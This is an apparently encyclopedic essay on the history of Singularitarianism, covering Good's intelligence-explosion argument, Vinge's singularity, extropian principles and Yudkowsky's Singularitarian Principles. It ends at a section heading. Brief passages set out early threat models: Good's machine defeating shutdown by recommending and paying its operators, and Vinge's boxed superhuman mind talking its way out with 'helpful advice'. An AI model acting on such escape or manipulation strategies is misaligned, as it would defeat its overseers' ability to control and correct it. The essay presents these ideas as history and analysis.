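# Early Singularitarian thought and the Singularitarian Principles

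## What did "the Singularity" mean before anyone called themselves a Singularitarian?

Singularitarianism was a small movement that formed around 2000 on email lists for transhumanists, people who hold that humans should use technology to overcome the limits of their bodies and minds. Its members believed that technology could create an intelligence greater than any human's, thought this would be good, and meant to help bring it about. They called this event and the change in history they expected to follow it the Singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer on artificial intelligence, gave the fullest statement of their beliefs in "The Singularitarian Principles", a web document dated 1 January 2000 and revised until April 2001. The movement gained an organisation in July 2000, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research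 Institute (MIRI).

The word "Singularity" was older than the movement, and by 2000 people were using it for claims that do not fit together very well.

### Von Neumann's remark

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved, for instance by going to infinity. The earliest known use of the word for the human future is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a long obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam for his friend, who had worked on game theory, quantum theory and the first electronic computers. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster. He wrote that this pace gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

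Ulam paraphrases the conversation in only one sentence and gives no date. He does not make clear which of the two men used the word "singularity", though later writers credit von Neumann. The sentence does not mention thinking machines. The one before it describes von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop caring about abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind", so the conversation seems to have been about human interests and habits changing beyond recognition.

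Elsewhere, von Neumann did come close to the idea of self-improving machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, posted by Luke Muehlhauser as lukeprog (2012), collects early statements of this sort. In lectures in December 1949, von Neumann described a critical size for automata. An automaton below that size can build only things simpler than itself, but above it the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and capable than itself. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that once machine thinking had begun, it would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control.

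### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good turned this kind of expectation into an argument. In his first version, Good (1962) supposed that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Building one with the latent intelligence of a baby would then probably take many times the money, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one, at which point science would develop explosively.

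The version everyone quotes is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
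5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good moves quickly from step 3 to step 4 without explaining why a machine that designs better than people could also design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing reasoning much later, in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the first such machine, it is one of the machines people can make. Because it is a better designer than they are, it can make something more intelligent than any of those machines, and therefore more intelligent than itself. The next machine can do the same. This argument seems right, but it leaves open how large each gain would be, and a long series of shrinking gains would hardly be an explosion.

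The argument is also conditional. It covers what follows once an ultraintelligent machine exists and gives no reason to think that anyone can build one. Chalmers makes this plain by splitting the case into three premises: there will be AI of at least human level, it will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that will lead to AI of far greater than human level. Good's reasoning supports the last of these. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is something that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacities, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. Chalmers also notes that the whole argument assumes there is such a property as intelligence and that it can be compared between systems. Good's only support for the existence of the first machine was his estimate that it was more probable than not that someone would build it within the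 twentieth century.

The proviso about docility is easy to miss, and Chalmers's quotation of the passage stops just before it. The condition is odd because Good hopes the machine will explain how to control it, which it will do only if it is already cooperative. His other writings show that he took the difficulty seriously. In the passages that lukeprog reprints, Good wrote in 1959 that the important thing would be to give such machines "the aim of serving human beings". By 1970 he was explaining that switching off the power might fail because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people would have to watch its motivation, as they do with politicians.

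Even so, his 1965 paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine.

### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its lasting name. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983, he published a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*. He calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

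In the *Omni* piece, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a turning point, which he likened to the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole, and humans would no longer be able to understand the world that followed. As evidence, he thought his fellow science-fiction writers already felt the obstacle, because an author who wanted to set a realistic story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

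Vinge made the same point in *True Names and Other Dangers*, a 1987 collection of his stories, which is where Yudkowsky first encountered it. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a September 1998 message to the Extropians list, an email forum for transhumanists, Yudkowsky described borrowing the book from the library and reading on page 47 that history would reach "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He had grown up wanting to build his own planet and explore the galaxy with effective immortality. "My world was altered," he wrote. He quoted the passage again in July 2001, in a message to the same list titled *Re: What is the singularity?*, and explained the comparison with a black hole. He said that the known laws of physics break down as a model at the centre of a black hole, and that Vinge had trouble modelling a future that contains beings more intelligent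 than himself.

The long statement came ten years after *Omni*, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored with the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth was close, and that its cause would be the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. He saw four routes to them:

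- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

All the routes except the biological one depend on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast of superhuman intelligence within thirty years mainly on the steady growth of computing power. After a friend pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for the previous thirty years, he gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also acknowledged that it might never happen. At a 1992 workshop, most participants estimated that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that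 single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, which could leave machines as much as ten orders of magnitude short. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would flatten in the early 2000s and superhuman machine intelligence would never emerge.

Vinge argued that competition would keep people from choosing to prevent the Singularity. In his view, every advance in automation brings an economic, military or artistic advantage so compelling that a ban only guarantees that someone else gets there first. Even if every government understood and feared the threat, the work would go on. He treated this as close to a law of human nature and did not discuss cases in which states have held back from a useful weapon or technique, so his reasons do not fully support his conclusion that the Singularity will come if it can.

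Vinge also did not expect people to be able to keep a superhuman machine confined. Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology, had proposed confining such machines so that people could examine their output and use it safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that would set the prisoner free. This example involved only what he called weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind running fast. Strong superhumanity would be a better mind, and he doubted that a thousand years of dog thought, however fast, would add up to one human insight. He did not think building rules into the machine would work either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition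 would favour the rivals.

Vinge had hoped that the routes through human beings, which he grouped as "intelligence amplification", would be safer than AI. He still thought they were probably easier, because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in people. But he gave up the hope that they would be safer, noting that amplified individuals might form a sinister elite and that humans carry a long inheritance of deadly competition. For these reasons, he complained that Good had seen the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

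### Three claims under one name

Vinge's 1993 paper opens with accelerating progress, describes an opaque wall across the future, and bases its argument on runaway growth in intelligence. Many readers took one or another of these ideas to be the meaning of "Singularity". Yudkowsky separated them in a September 2007 post on the blog of the institute that became MIRI, calling them Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. The *Singularity* page on the wiki of LessWrong, a community that grew up around his later writing, ties the first to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the second to Vinge and the third to Good.

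**Accelerating change** is the idea that technological advances speed up further advances, so each period brings more change than the last. People, however, intuitively expect change to continue at its recent pace. In a stronger version, change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict when new technologies will arrive. Kurzweil used this approach to date the Singularity to 2045. John Smart, a futurist writing when the Singularitarian movement was young, made a looser forecast in *What is the Singularity?* (2001). He expected technological change to become "effectively instantaneous" from a human point of view in about 20 to 140 years.

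**The event horizon** is the claim that people cannot foresee what minds greater than human will do once those minds shape events, just as a novelist cannot write a believable story set in 2100. The name comes from the boundary around a black hole from behind which no light escapes. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University keeps in a database of predictions, Vinge explained that he used the word "Singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

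Good's **intelligence explosion** is a claim about a mechanism. He predicted that a series of more intelligent machines would follow the first one able to improve on its makers' designs, and that people would no longer be the main inventors.

These can all be true in a mild form, but their stronger versions contradict each other. If forecasters can use smooth curves to predict what technology will exist decades after superhuman minds arrive, then the future past that point is not opaque. Smart recognized this conflict and disagreed with the proposal that later events must be "future-incomprehensible". Vinge could consistently use a hardware trend to predict when the Singularity would begin, because he claimed ignorance only of what would come after it.

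Accelerating change and the intelligence explosion differ over what drives the process. Human engineers produced the exponential growth in computing, and there is little reason for the old curve to hold if something faster or cleverer that also improves itself replaces them. Nor does an explosion need earlier acceleration; it could follow fifty years of slow progress if one group finally found the right program. Vinge made this distinction when he wrote that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas for Vinge himself "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity".

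The event horizon and the intelligence explosion both start from superhuman minds, but they differ on how much can be predicted. Someone who says that intelligence will go on rising, or that a docile machine would help its makers, is making predictions about what lies beyond the horizon. If nothing could be known about it, Good's worry about the machine's aims would make no sense. Vinge did not claim that nothing could be known, since he thought that people, as the initiators, could set the initial conditions and so might nudge the outcome.

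The division into schools is only rough. Good, the supposed founder of the explosion school, also wrote that an intelligence explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way" (as quoted on organism.earth). Chalmers calls Yudkowsky's taxonomy useful but divides the meanings differently. He distinguished a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity, and took an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism as the core sense. His loose sense combines acceleration and unpredictability, which is probably how most people used the word.

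Singularitarians had their own short definition of the Singularity, which *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) gives as "the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence". This definition names an event and leaves open its speed, date and aftermath. It is closest to Vinge's 1993 usage.

### Superintelligence, seed AI and hard takeoff

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Chalmers defines it as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. "Smarter than human" is a much lower standard, and arguments about the Singularity often depend on how long it takes to get from that level to superintelligence.

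Yudkowsky proposed to reach the Singularity through seed AI, an AI that starts out less capable than a human and is built to improve its own design repeatedly. *The Plan to Singularity* assumes that such a program will enhance itself until it can decide what to do next. Because Good's argument began with a machine already far more capable than any human designer, Yudkowsky's argument needs the further assumption that a mind weaker than its programmers can still make useful improvements to itself.

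A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence that is too fast for people to react to. Vinge had something like it in mind when he asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first awakening. An intelligence explosion could be slower, since each generation of machines might take years to design the next. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length online whether AIs would improve their own abilities very quickly, or "foom". A later volume by Hanson and Yudkowsky collects the exchange.

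Hanson had been examining these ideas since the 1990s, when he published a critical discussion of Vinge's concept on the web. Much of the discussion took place on the Extropians list, which opened in 1991. The list took its name from extropianism, an optimistic and individualist form of transhumanism that the philosopher Max More had set out with the Extropy Institute. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, also later developed ideas from the list in public writing. In February 2001, Smart estimated that only a few tens of thousands of people had come across the idea of the Singularity, most of them through the web.

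## What did the movement inherit from extropianism and transhumanism, and where did it differ?

The early Singularitarians came out of the Extropians list and brought much of its philosophy with them. Extropianism had started with a magazine. Max More and Tom Morrow founded *Extropy* in 1988, and they counted libertarian politics among its topics from the first issue, as the sociologist James Hughes records in IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. More founded the Extropy Institute in the early 1990s. According to Goertzel (2010), in *Ben Goertzel interviews Max More*, he also organised five Extro conferences, the first explicitly transhumanist ones, and set up a British cryonics organisation. (Cryonics is the freezing of people who have just died, in the hope that future medicine can revive them.)

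The word "extropy" plays on entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. More used it to mean a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve, and an Extropian was someone who sought to increase these. The Observer (1995) described the group's customs, which included Extropian T-shirts, a special handshake, the greeting "Upward and Outward!" and taking hopeful new names, as More, formerly Max O'Connor, had done.

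### The Extropian Principles

More wrote the group's statement of belief and revised it several times. Version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) has seven parts, and each describes something a person should do:

1. Perpetual Progress: seek more intelligence, more wisdom and an indefinite lifespan, and treat no limit as beyond question, whether it is biological, cultural or political.
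2. Self-Transformation: keep improving yourself morally, intellectually and physically, through critical thinking and experiment, and through changes to the body and brain as these become possible.
3. Practical Optimism: expect good results and work for them, without waiting for God or the state to provide them.
4. Intelligent Technology: use science and technology to get past the limits of biology and environment, but value them as means to a better life.
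5. Open Society: support free speech, experimentation, the rule of law and decentralised power, and prefer exchange to compulsion.
6. Self-Direction: think independently, take responsibility for the results of your choices, and respect other people's right to direct their own lives.
7. Rational Thinking: prefer reason to faith, admit mistakes, and accept no person, institution or book as a final authority.

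The Extropian Principles are mostly advice on how to live. Max More deliberately left out particular technologies and conclusions, and the word "Singularity" does not appear in the seven principles. He listed fifteen developments that he expected to speed up the transformation of human life, and artificial intelligence is tenth, between fast electronic communications and neuroscience.

The 1998 version of the Extropian Principles (3.0) was politically milder than the 1995 version (2.6), which had five principles: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. Spontaneous Order is the idea that good arrangements arise from many people's free choices without a central plan. Max More saw the free market as its embodiment and wrote that society was evolving away from democracy, as well as from feudalism and authoritarianism, towards a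 system of widely distributed power. In version 3.0 he replaced Spontaneous Order with Open Society. Extropians could now pursue their goals under many kinds of social order, though not under theocracies or totalitarian states, and he no longer tied those goals to any particular economic structure.

Some members preferred the older wording. In October 2000 Elaine Walker urged the Extropians list to reread version 2.5, which she found easy to remember and chant, and which she thought had more "GRIT" than the new one. Yudkowsky took no side on the Extropian text in his reply, *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0*. He thought she cared about the same qualities in such a document as he did, so he asked what she thought of his own Principles, then looked them over and decided they needed revision. The exchange shows that he saw his Principles as the same kind of document as More's, a short statement that people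 could adopt and live by, though it doesn't compare the two philosophies.

### A broader transhumanism

Extropianism was only one kind of transhumanism. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to support discussion and public awareness of transhumanist thinking, according to its entry in Nanotechnology Now's *extropian sites*. In the same year, an international group drew up the Transhumanist Declaration. Its signatories expected technology to change humanity radically and claimed that people have a moral right to use it on themselves. They thought openness to new technology would serve people better than attempts to ban it. They also supported the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial minds and animals, but did not support any political party.

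Bostrom later described transhumanism's aim as exploration. He argued that human life today occupies a tiny part of the space of possible ways of living, thinking and feeling, and that other parts may be extremely valuable. A socialist can accept this, as can someone with no opinion on whether machines will ever think. The Transhumanist Declaration shows that opposition to technology bans was not limited to libertarians, which matters for tracing what Singularitarians inherited.

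### From believer to activist

Mark Plus, whom the Observer named as a notable Extropian, coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991. *Lexicon of Terms*, which appears to be a copy of the Extropy Institute's dictionary of new words, gives his definition as a person who "believes the concept of a Singularity". Plus was inventing many words at the time, including others from August 1991 for the economics of immortal existence, the process of recovering from belief in a God, and the habit of putting off one's arrangements for cryonics. "Singularitarian" seems to have begun as part of this half-serious vocabulary.

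Yudkowsky wanted to spread the Singularity idea separately from extropianism well before he took over the word "Singularitarian". In late 1996, while drafting a letter to introduce the Singularity to outsiders, he told the mailing list not to mention the word "Extropian" unless necessary, because they were "packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". He wanted the idea to reach most of the human race as soon as possible. Damien Sullivan replied in *Re: Extropian Form Letter* that some members might find the strong concept of the Singularity more cultish than extropianism in general. He also asked how African and Bangladeshi peasants would respond to the letter.

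Yudkowsky later recalled, in a passage quoted in an Alignment Forum entry, that Plus had not done much with the term. When he decided to build a movement, he asked Plus for "ownership of the word" and got it. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) quotes the old definition as a person who "advocates the idea" that technological progress will cause a singularity. This is slightly stronger than the lexicon's "believes", but both describe an attitude towards an idea. Yudkowsky redefined a Singularitarian as someone who acts to make a Singularity more likely.

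The new definition excluded many people who took the idea seriously. Vinge, for example, expected the Singularity and worried about it, so he would fit Plus's definition but not clearly Yudkowsky's. Gordon Worley, who edited the movement's *Singularitarian FAQ*, likewise wrote in it that a person can think the Singularity will occur without being a Singularitarian. Later writers often ignored this distinction and used the word for anyone who predicts a technological singularity.

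The stress on action had a precedent in More's Practical Optimism. More had contrasted it with faith that some outside force will solve our problems, which he thought made people passive. Yudkowsky likewise distinguished events that people make happen from events that are fated to happen whatever anyone does, and he put the Singularity in the first group. Worley was less consistent. He called the Singularity inevitable and concluded that Singularitarians should concentrate on making it safe, but he also said that they worked to bring it about as quickly as possible.

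### Yudkowsky's account of the movement's ancestry

In the Principles, Yudkowsky traced Singularitarian thought to "transhumanist anarchocapitalism", which he traced to libertarian science fiction, and that in turn to science and engineering. Anarchocapitalists hold that markets and voluntary agreements can replace the whole state, including its police and courts. His account of these origins is partly right but too simple.

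His wording shows the anarchocapitalist influence. He told Singularitarians not to suppress other people's technologies, then explained that the rule, "as with anarchocapitalism", forbids only starting the suppression. They may suppress a project that deliberately moves against them. Libertarians apply the same rule to force. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* (Krieger, Forste and colleagues) describes most Extropians as having a "live and let live" attitude so long as the other person does not initiate the threat of force.

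Yudkowsky's distrust of authority also has close parallels in More's work. Yudkowsky wrote that neither he, nor Vinge, nor the Singularity Institute had any authority over other Singularitarians except what they chose to grant, and he credited this attitude to the movement's transhumanist heritage. He also argued that an organisation of a thousand people exists only as a "common delusion" in a thousand minds. More had similarly argued in 1989 that the state has no real existence and that people can abolish it only by changing what they believe and do, a view he called "deep anarchy". There is no direct evidence that Yudkowsky took the argument from More, but the people he worked among already had a term for it.

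Yudkowsky's phrase "transhumanist anarchocapitalism" described the part of transhumanism he knew best. By 2000, it fit early extropianism better than transhumanism generally. Max More had dropped the praise of free markets from his principles two years earlier, and the World Transhumanist Association had never asked for a commitment to free markets.

The extropian reading list gives some support to the link through science fiction. Max More recommended Robert Heinlein, L. Neil Smith, Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and Vinge's "The Ungoverned", in which a region with no government has to fight off a neighbouring state. Vinge therefore belongs to libertarian science fiction as well as to the history of the Singularity. Marc Stiegler, whose *The Gentle Seduction* is among More's ten core books, is another link because the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes him using "singularity" in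 the magazine *Analog* in 1989.

But the same list includes the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ronald Coase, and its ten core books include David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, a defence of anarchocapitalism. Extropians could get their politics from political writers as well as from novels. They could also get their science directly, from Eric Drexler on nanotechnology, Hans Moravec on robots and Richard Dawkins on evolution, whose books are also among the ten. Extropianism drew on several sources at once, and there is little reason to think that each one led to the next.

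Vinge also influenced Yudkowsky directly. Yudkowsky reprinted the *True Names* passage in the Principles and called it the final heart of the Singularity for him. He also took much of his vocabulary from Vinge. "Transcend", meaning to become vastly superhuman, and "Powers", the beings who have done so, both come from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Other science fiction had a smaller influence. Worley, for instance, refers to an AI as "ve", a pronoun he credits to the novelist Greg Egan.

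Singularitarians inherited their love of machines from transhumanists in general. Yudkowsky described an inherited "fascination with really cool technology" and said that the group would forgive mystical talk more easily from someone who spent their spare time hacking Linux. Transhumanists, Extropians and Singularitarians also shared a hostility to bans. Max More thought the coercive suppression of bad ideas was more dangerous than the ideas themselves, and Extropians used "Rif" as a mocking word for supporters of Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against genetic engineering. Yudkowsky shared this hostility, but he noted that "an intellectual heritage isn't an argument" and gave separate reasons for opposing bans.

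His account of the ancestry also omits the wish to help everyone. Yudkowsky said he got into the subject to solve "all the problems of the world", including child abuse, poverty, torture and death. This motive owes little to anarchocapitalism and is behind his sharpest disagreement with Extropian ethics.

### One event before everything else

Worley described Singularitarians as an outgrowth of the transhumanist community "more on technological than philosophical grounds". They worked only on technologies that would lead to the Singularity, because they expected other advances to become moot afterwards or come much faster with superhuman help.

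Extropians spread their support across life extension, space settlement, smart drugs, nanotechnology and AI, and many arranged to be frozen after death. The Singularity is question 24 in Krieger and colleagues' FAQ, after questions on cryonics and a form of English without the verb "to be".

Suppose a young researcher in 2000 has to choose between working on a drug to slow ageing and working on a program that might become a seed AI. If superintelligence is twenty years away and will be able to cure ageing, the drug helps only those who would otherwise die before then. On Worley's reasoning, the researcher should work on the AI. But this assumes that superintelligence will come soon, that it will be friendly, and that one more researcher can make a difference. If any of these is false, the drug may well be the better choice. Cryonics is similarly useful as insurance, because it could work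 in any future with good enough medicine, even if no one has built a superhuman mind.

The two groups also differed on self-improvement. More's methods for augmenting the mind included meditation, visualisation and critical thinking as well as drugs and computers. Yudkowsky insisted that greater-than-human intelligence has to involve better hardware, and that a new personal philosophy does not count. Working on one's own character was therefore progress towards the Extropian goal, but it did not bring about the Singularity.

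Even so, Yudkowsky kept the idea of self-transformation. He wrote that people who picture the most intelligent being they can imagine will start to reshape themselves in its image, and that with enough knowledge of cognitive science they can find and counteract some of their biases. In 1993, More had proposed a similar exercise with the "optimal persona", an imagined model of the ideal person one wants to become. Yudkowsky's model was a superintelligence instead of a better version of oneself, and he valued the resulting rationality partly as a protection against fanaticism.

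Worley and Yudkowsky were also much more willing to speak of utopia than Max More, who rejected plans for a perfect society and preferred an open framework that people could keep improving. Worley said Singularitarians thought the Singularity would come about as close to utopia as possible. Their views were closer to More's than this suggests, because the utopia Yudkowsky hoped for was endless growth for every person, and More had already called for advancing without end in his first principle.

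### Self-interest and a shared fate

Yudkowsky observed that a number of transhumanist ethical philosophies were selfish "in a foundational sense". He meant a formal selfishness, in which any good reason for acting must ultimately refer to the agent's own interests or values. Giving to charity because people enjoy it is selfish in this sense, and perfectly acceptable. He thought the attitude was part of an overreaction to communism.

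More's principles partly fit this description. He saw benevolence as a disposition to be helpful, not an obligation to sacrifice one's interests, and he recommended it partly because others are more likely to be kind in return. He wanted Extropians to focus on transforming themselves and to improve others only by example and persuasion. But his individualism did not permit dominating others, because he also required Extropians to respect everyone else's self-direction.

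Yudkowsky did not demand altruism either, but he required Singularitarians to be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity. People could be "in it for the godhood" if they believed godhood was available to everyone else. If they expected the Singularity to exterminate humanity, they had to believe it would exterminate them too. Someone who hoped to be the first to transfer their mind into a computer, take control of everything and leave the others behind was a "posthumanist", not a Singularitarian.

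More would also have objected to that person, because taking control of everyone violates their self-direction. The two positions differ more clearly in a case without coercion. An Extropian who enhanced her own mind, moved to a distant asteroid and left everyone else on Earth free but mortal would break none of More's seven principles. But by Yudkowsky's definition, she would not be a Singularitarian if this private escape was all she was working for.

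He argued for the rule by analogy with libertarianism. A libertarian, he wrote, advocates liberty for a whole society, perhaps for entirely selfish reasons, while a person who wants liberty only for himself could just as well support a dictatorship. In the same way, a Singularitarian advocates a Singularity for the whole human race, whatever the motive. This let him ask for a common outcome without telling his individualist readers that their ethics were wrong. But the argument is about how to use a word, and it gives someone who would rather be a posthumanist no reason to change their mind.

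He also worried about the movement's reputation. He feared that people who wanted a Singularity only for a chosen few would take over the word, and that critics would then be correct to call Singularitarians Nazis. Transhumanists had faced this suspicion before. In 1996 Dale Carrico coined a joking variation on "grey goo" (runaway nanomachines that consume everything) for the mistaken idea that the Singularity would wipe out everyone except transhumanists, and that some transhumanists would welcome it.

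### More on the Singularity

More's (2001) updated dictionary of extropian terms has an entry for the Singularity and lists "singularitarian" among the obvious words he had yet to add. He defined the Singularity as a point or short period when "our self-guided evolutionary development accelerates enormously", so that nobody can reliably conceive of anything beyond it. Nanotechnology, neuroscience, AI and perhaps the uploading of minds into computers would together drive it. Yudkowsky defined the Singularity as the creation of a smarter-than-human mind, whereas More treated AI as one of several causes of an acceleration in humanity's own development.

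More also proposed the word "Surge" for a slower Singularity, one that takes between a few months and a few years instead of weeks or hours. He thought economic, cultural and political factors might slow it down, or that superintelligence might take longer to develop than some people expected. Even a Surge would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, so More's view of the pace was still fairly close to the Singularitarians'.

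A deeper disagreement is implicit in More's Open Society principle, although he did not apply it to the Singularity there. More argued that no group of experts can understand and control something as complex as a society, and that changes to complex systems have unintended consequences. He therefore preferred many small, parallel experiments to a single grand plan. A seed AI built by one team that then transforms the world looks much like a single grand plan. Yudkowsky's best reply was in his April 2001 revision, where he suggested that a Friendly AI might respect the choices of individual humans, and that if it did so for some people it would do so for all. Such an AI could leave people as free to experiment as More wanted, but only if its programmers got its goals right beforehand.

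## What do the Singularitarian Principles say?

"The Singularitarian Principles" is a set of nine short essays. Yudkowsky called four of them definitional (Singularity, Activism, Ultratechnology and Globalism) and five descriptive (Apotheosis, Solidarity, Intelligence, Independence and Nonsuppression). He wrote a compact edition, which he suggested reading first, and an extended edition that serves as a commentary on it.

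### From draft to revision

On 1 September 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) told the Extropians mailing list in *Principle of Nonsuppression* that he was still deciding whether to include Nonsuppression among the principles. Draft 0.1 preceded version 1.0, which is dated 1 January 2000. On that same day, Yudkowsky (2000) announced his much longer strategy document in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*. The extended edition of the Principles survives as version 1.0.2, which keeps the original date but includes his revisions of 19 April 2001.

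The surviving text is therefore not a reliable record of what he thought on January 1, 2000. The passage saying that the recent "invention of Friendly AI" had complicated his views probably comes from the revision. (Friendly AI was his term for an AI designed to have benevolent goals and keep them.) His mentions of the Singularity Institute are harder to date, because the institute opened in July 2000 but the plan he announced in January already had a section on starting one. The principle of Independence was certainly in the text by September 2000, because he told another list member to read it then.

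Yudkowsky wrote the Principles to make the community more cohesive, give outsiders a simple summary, and make it possible to say "Singularitarians believe" something without claiming that all of them did. He also wanted to strengthen people's commitment and, to some extent, to shape Singularitarians by shaping the idea they had signed up to. He had already said in March 1999, in a discussion of slogans titled *Re: The Extropian T-Shirt*, that people who wear a slogan feel obliged to live up to it. This was one reason he preferred "champions" of ultratechnology to "advocates".

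### Definitions and matters of degree

Yudkowsky wanted a definition that would still work when the Singularity was under way. He imagined a time a few years before it, with an AI on every personal computer and programmers openly discussing how to create a superintelligence. Everyone who took the Singularity seriously would be trying to influence it, so it would be hard to say which of them were Singularitarians. In draft 0.1 he tried to solve this by making every principle an absolute test that would apply even to an AI.

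The attempt mostly failed, because he had to add so many qualifications that most of the principles stopped being interesting. The four that survived became the definitional principles, though he admitted that they did not convey the spirit of the movement. He turned the others into descriptions of what most Singularitarians thought, which he expected to vary with people's opinions about the world. A person could reject most of the principles and still be a Singularitarian, but someone who fitted none of them almost certainly was not.

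*The Singularitarian Principles* defines a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating a greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable, and who works to that end. It then loosens this definition to include people who want only one kind of Singularity, treat it as a means to something else, think it merely better than the alternatives, or help out of curiosity. It even includes people who use "Singularity" to mean a drastic change caused by accelerating progress instead of by greater-than-human intelligence. This last exception seems too broad, because someone who works only to speed up progress may have no interest in creating such an intelligence.

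Yudkowsky also treated some principles as matters of degree, so that someone could be partly an activist, just as someone can be fairly tall. For Activism, he counted helping when an opportunity happens to arise as 25%, looking for opportunities as 50%, and full-scale planning to create them as 80%. He named no activity that would count as 100%, and the numbers are clearly illustrative. Grading people this way lets a movement have a committed core without expelling everyone else.

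The word "definitional" therefore has two senses. Yudkowsky insisted that Ultratechnology and Globalism were necessary conditions because he feared that other people would hijack the word "Singularitarian". He did not insist on this for the other two definitional principles. One of them, Activism, contains the core definition and is the only one with percentages.

### Singularity and Activism

The first principle concerns how the idea of the Singularity affects the people who hold it. Singularitarians disagreed about how large the gap between humans and their successors would be, whether positive feedback would drive the process, and where enhancement would stop. Yudkowsky thought these disagreements should make surprisingly little difference to how people act. Someone who expects only very fast economic growth, enough to end poverty and hunger, should probably divide their efforts about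 the same way as someone who expects machines to convert the whole planet into tiny computers and move every human into a private paradise.

He thought the beliefs matter in practice because the "Singularity-dream" changes the person who holds it. He distinguished this dream, which is only a human concept, from the "Singularity-event" itself. Dwelling on the dream, he thought, starts the self-transformation, an idea he had retained from extropianism.

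Yudkowsky's claim about effort is hard to accept. Someone who expects ordinary growth to be enough should support whatever raises productivity, perhaps better batteries or freer trade, while someone who thinks a superintelligence might destroy humanity should care a great deal about its goals, and perhaps about little else. Yudkowsky was turning towards the problem of a superintelligence's goals by the time he revised the text.

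It is also odd to call this principle definitional. The definitional principles were supposed to be absolute tests that apply even to AIs, but Yudkowsky described the effect on personality as "a human phenomenon", and it varies in strength.

The principle of Activism makes Yudkowsky's change from believer to activist part of the definition of a Singularitarian. He requires the Singularity to be a major goal, able to start new plans and not just influence existing ones. He had already been using the word this way in *Singularitarians policy* (Yudkowsky, 1999), where he said that his new mailing list would have no lurkers or posters, "only Singularitarians", and that anyone trying to bring about the Singularity was welcome even if they had no reason to post.

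He made the same allowance in the Principles. He admitted that many people's activism might consist of waiting for something to do, since planning takes time and talent, but they had to have the will to act. This was realistic for a tiny movement with little organisation, but it weakens the distinction he had just drawn, because a willing person waiting for a task looks the same from the outside as a person who merely believes.

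A more serious gap in the same definition is that someone who acts "to increase the chance of a Singularity" need not care whether it is a good one. About ten years later, a commenter in *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a discussion on LessWrong, reported that the Principles now had a large "obsolete" warning at the top, and thought the stated reason was a few sentences that supported "the Singularity" instead of a "friendly Singularity". This is second-hand evidence about the reason for the warning, but it describes the text correctly. Yudkowsky allowed people to limit their advocacy to a particular kind of Singularity, but did not require it.

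### Ultratechnology

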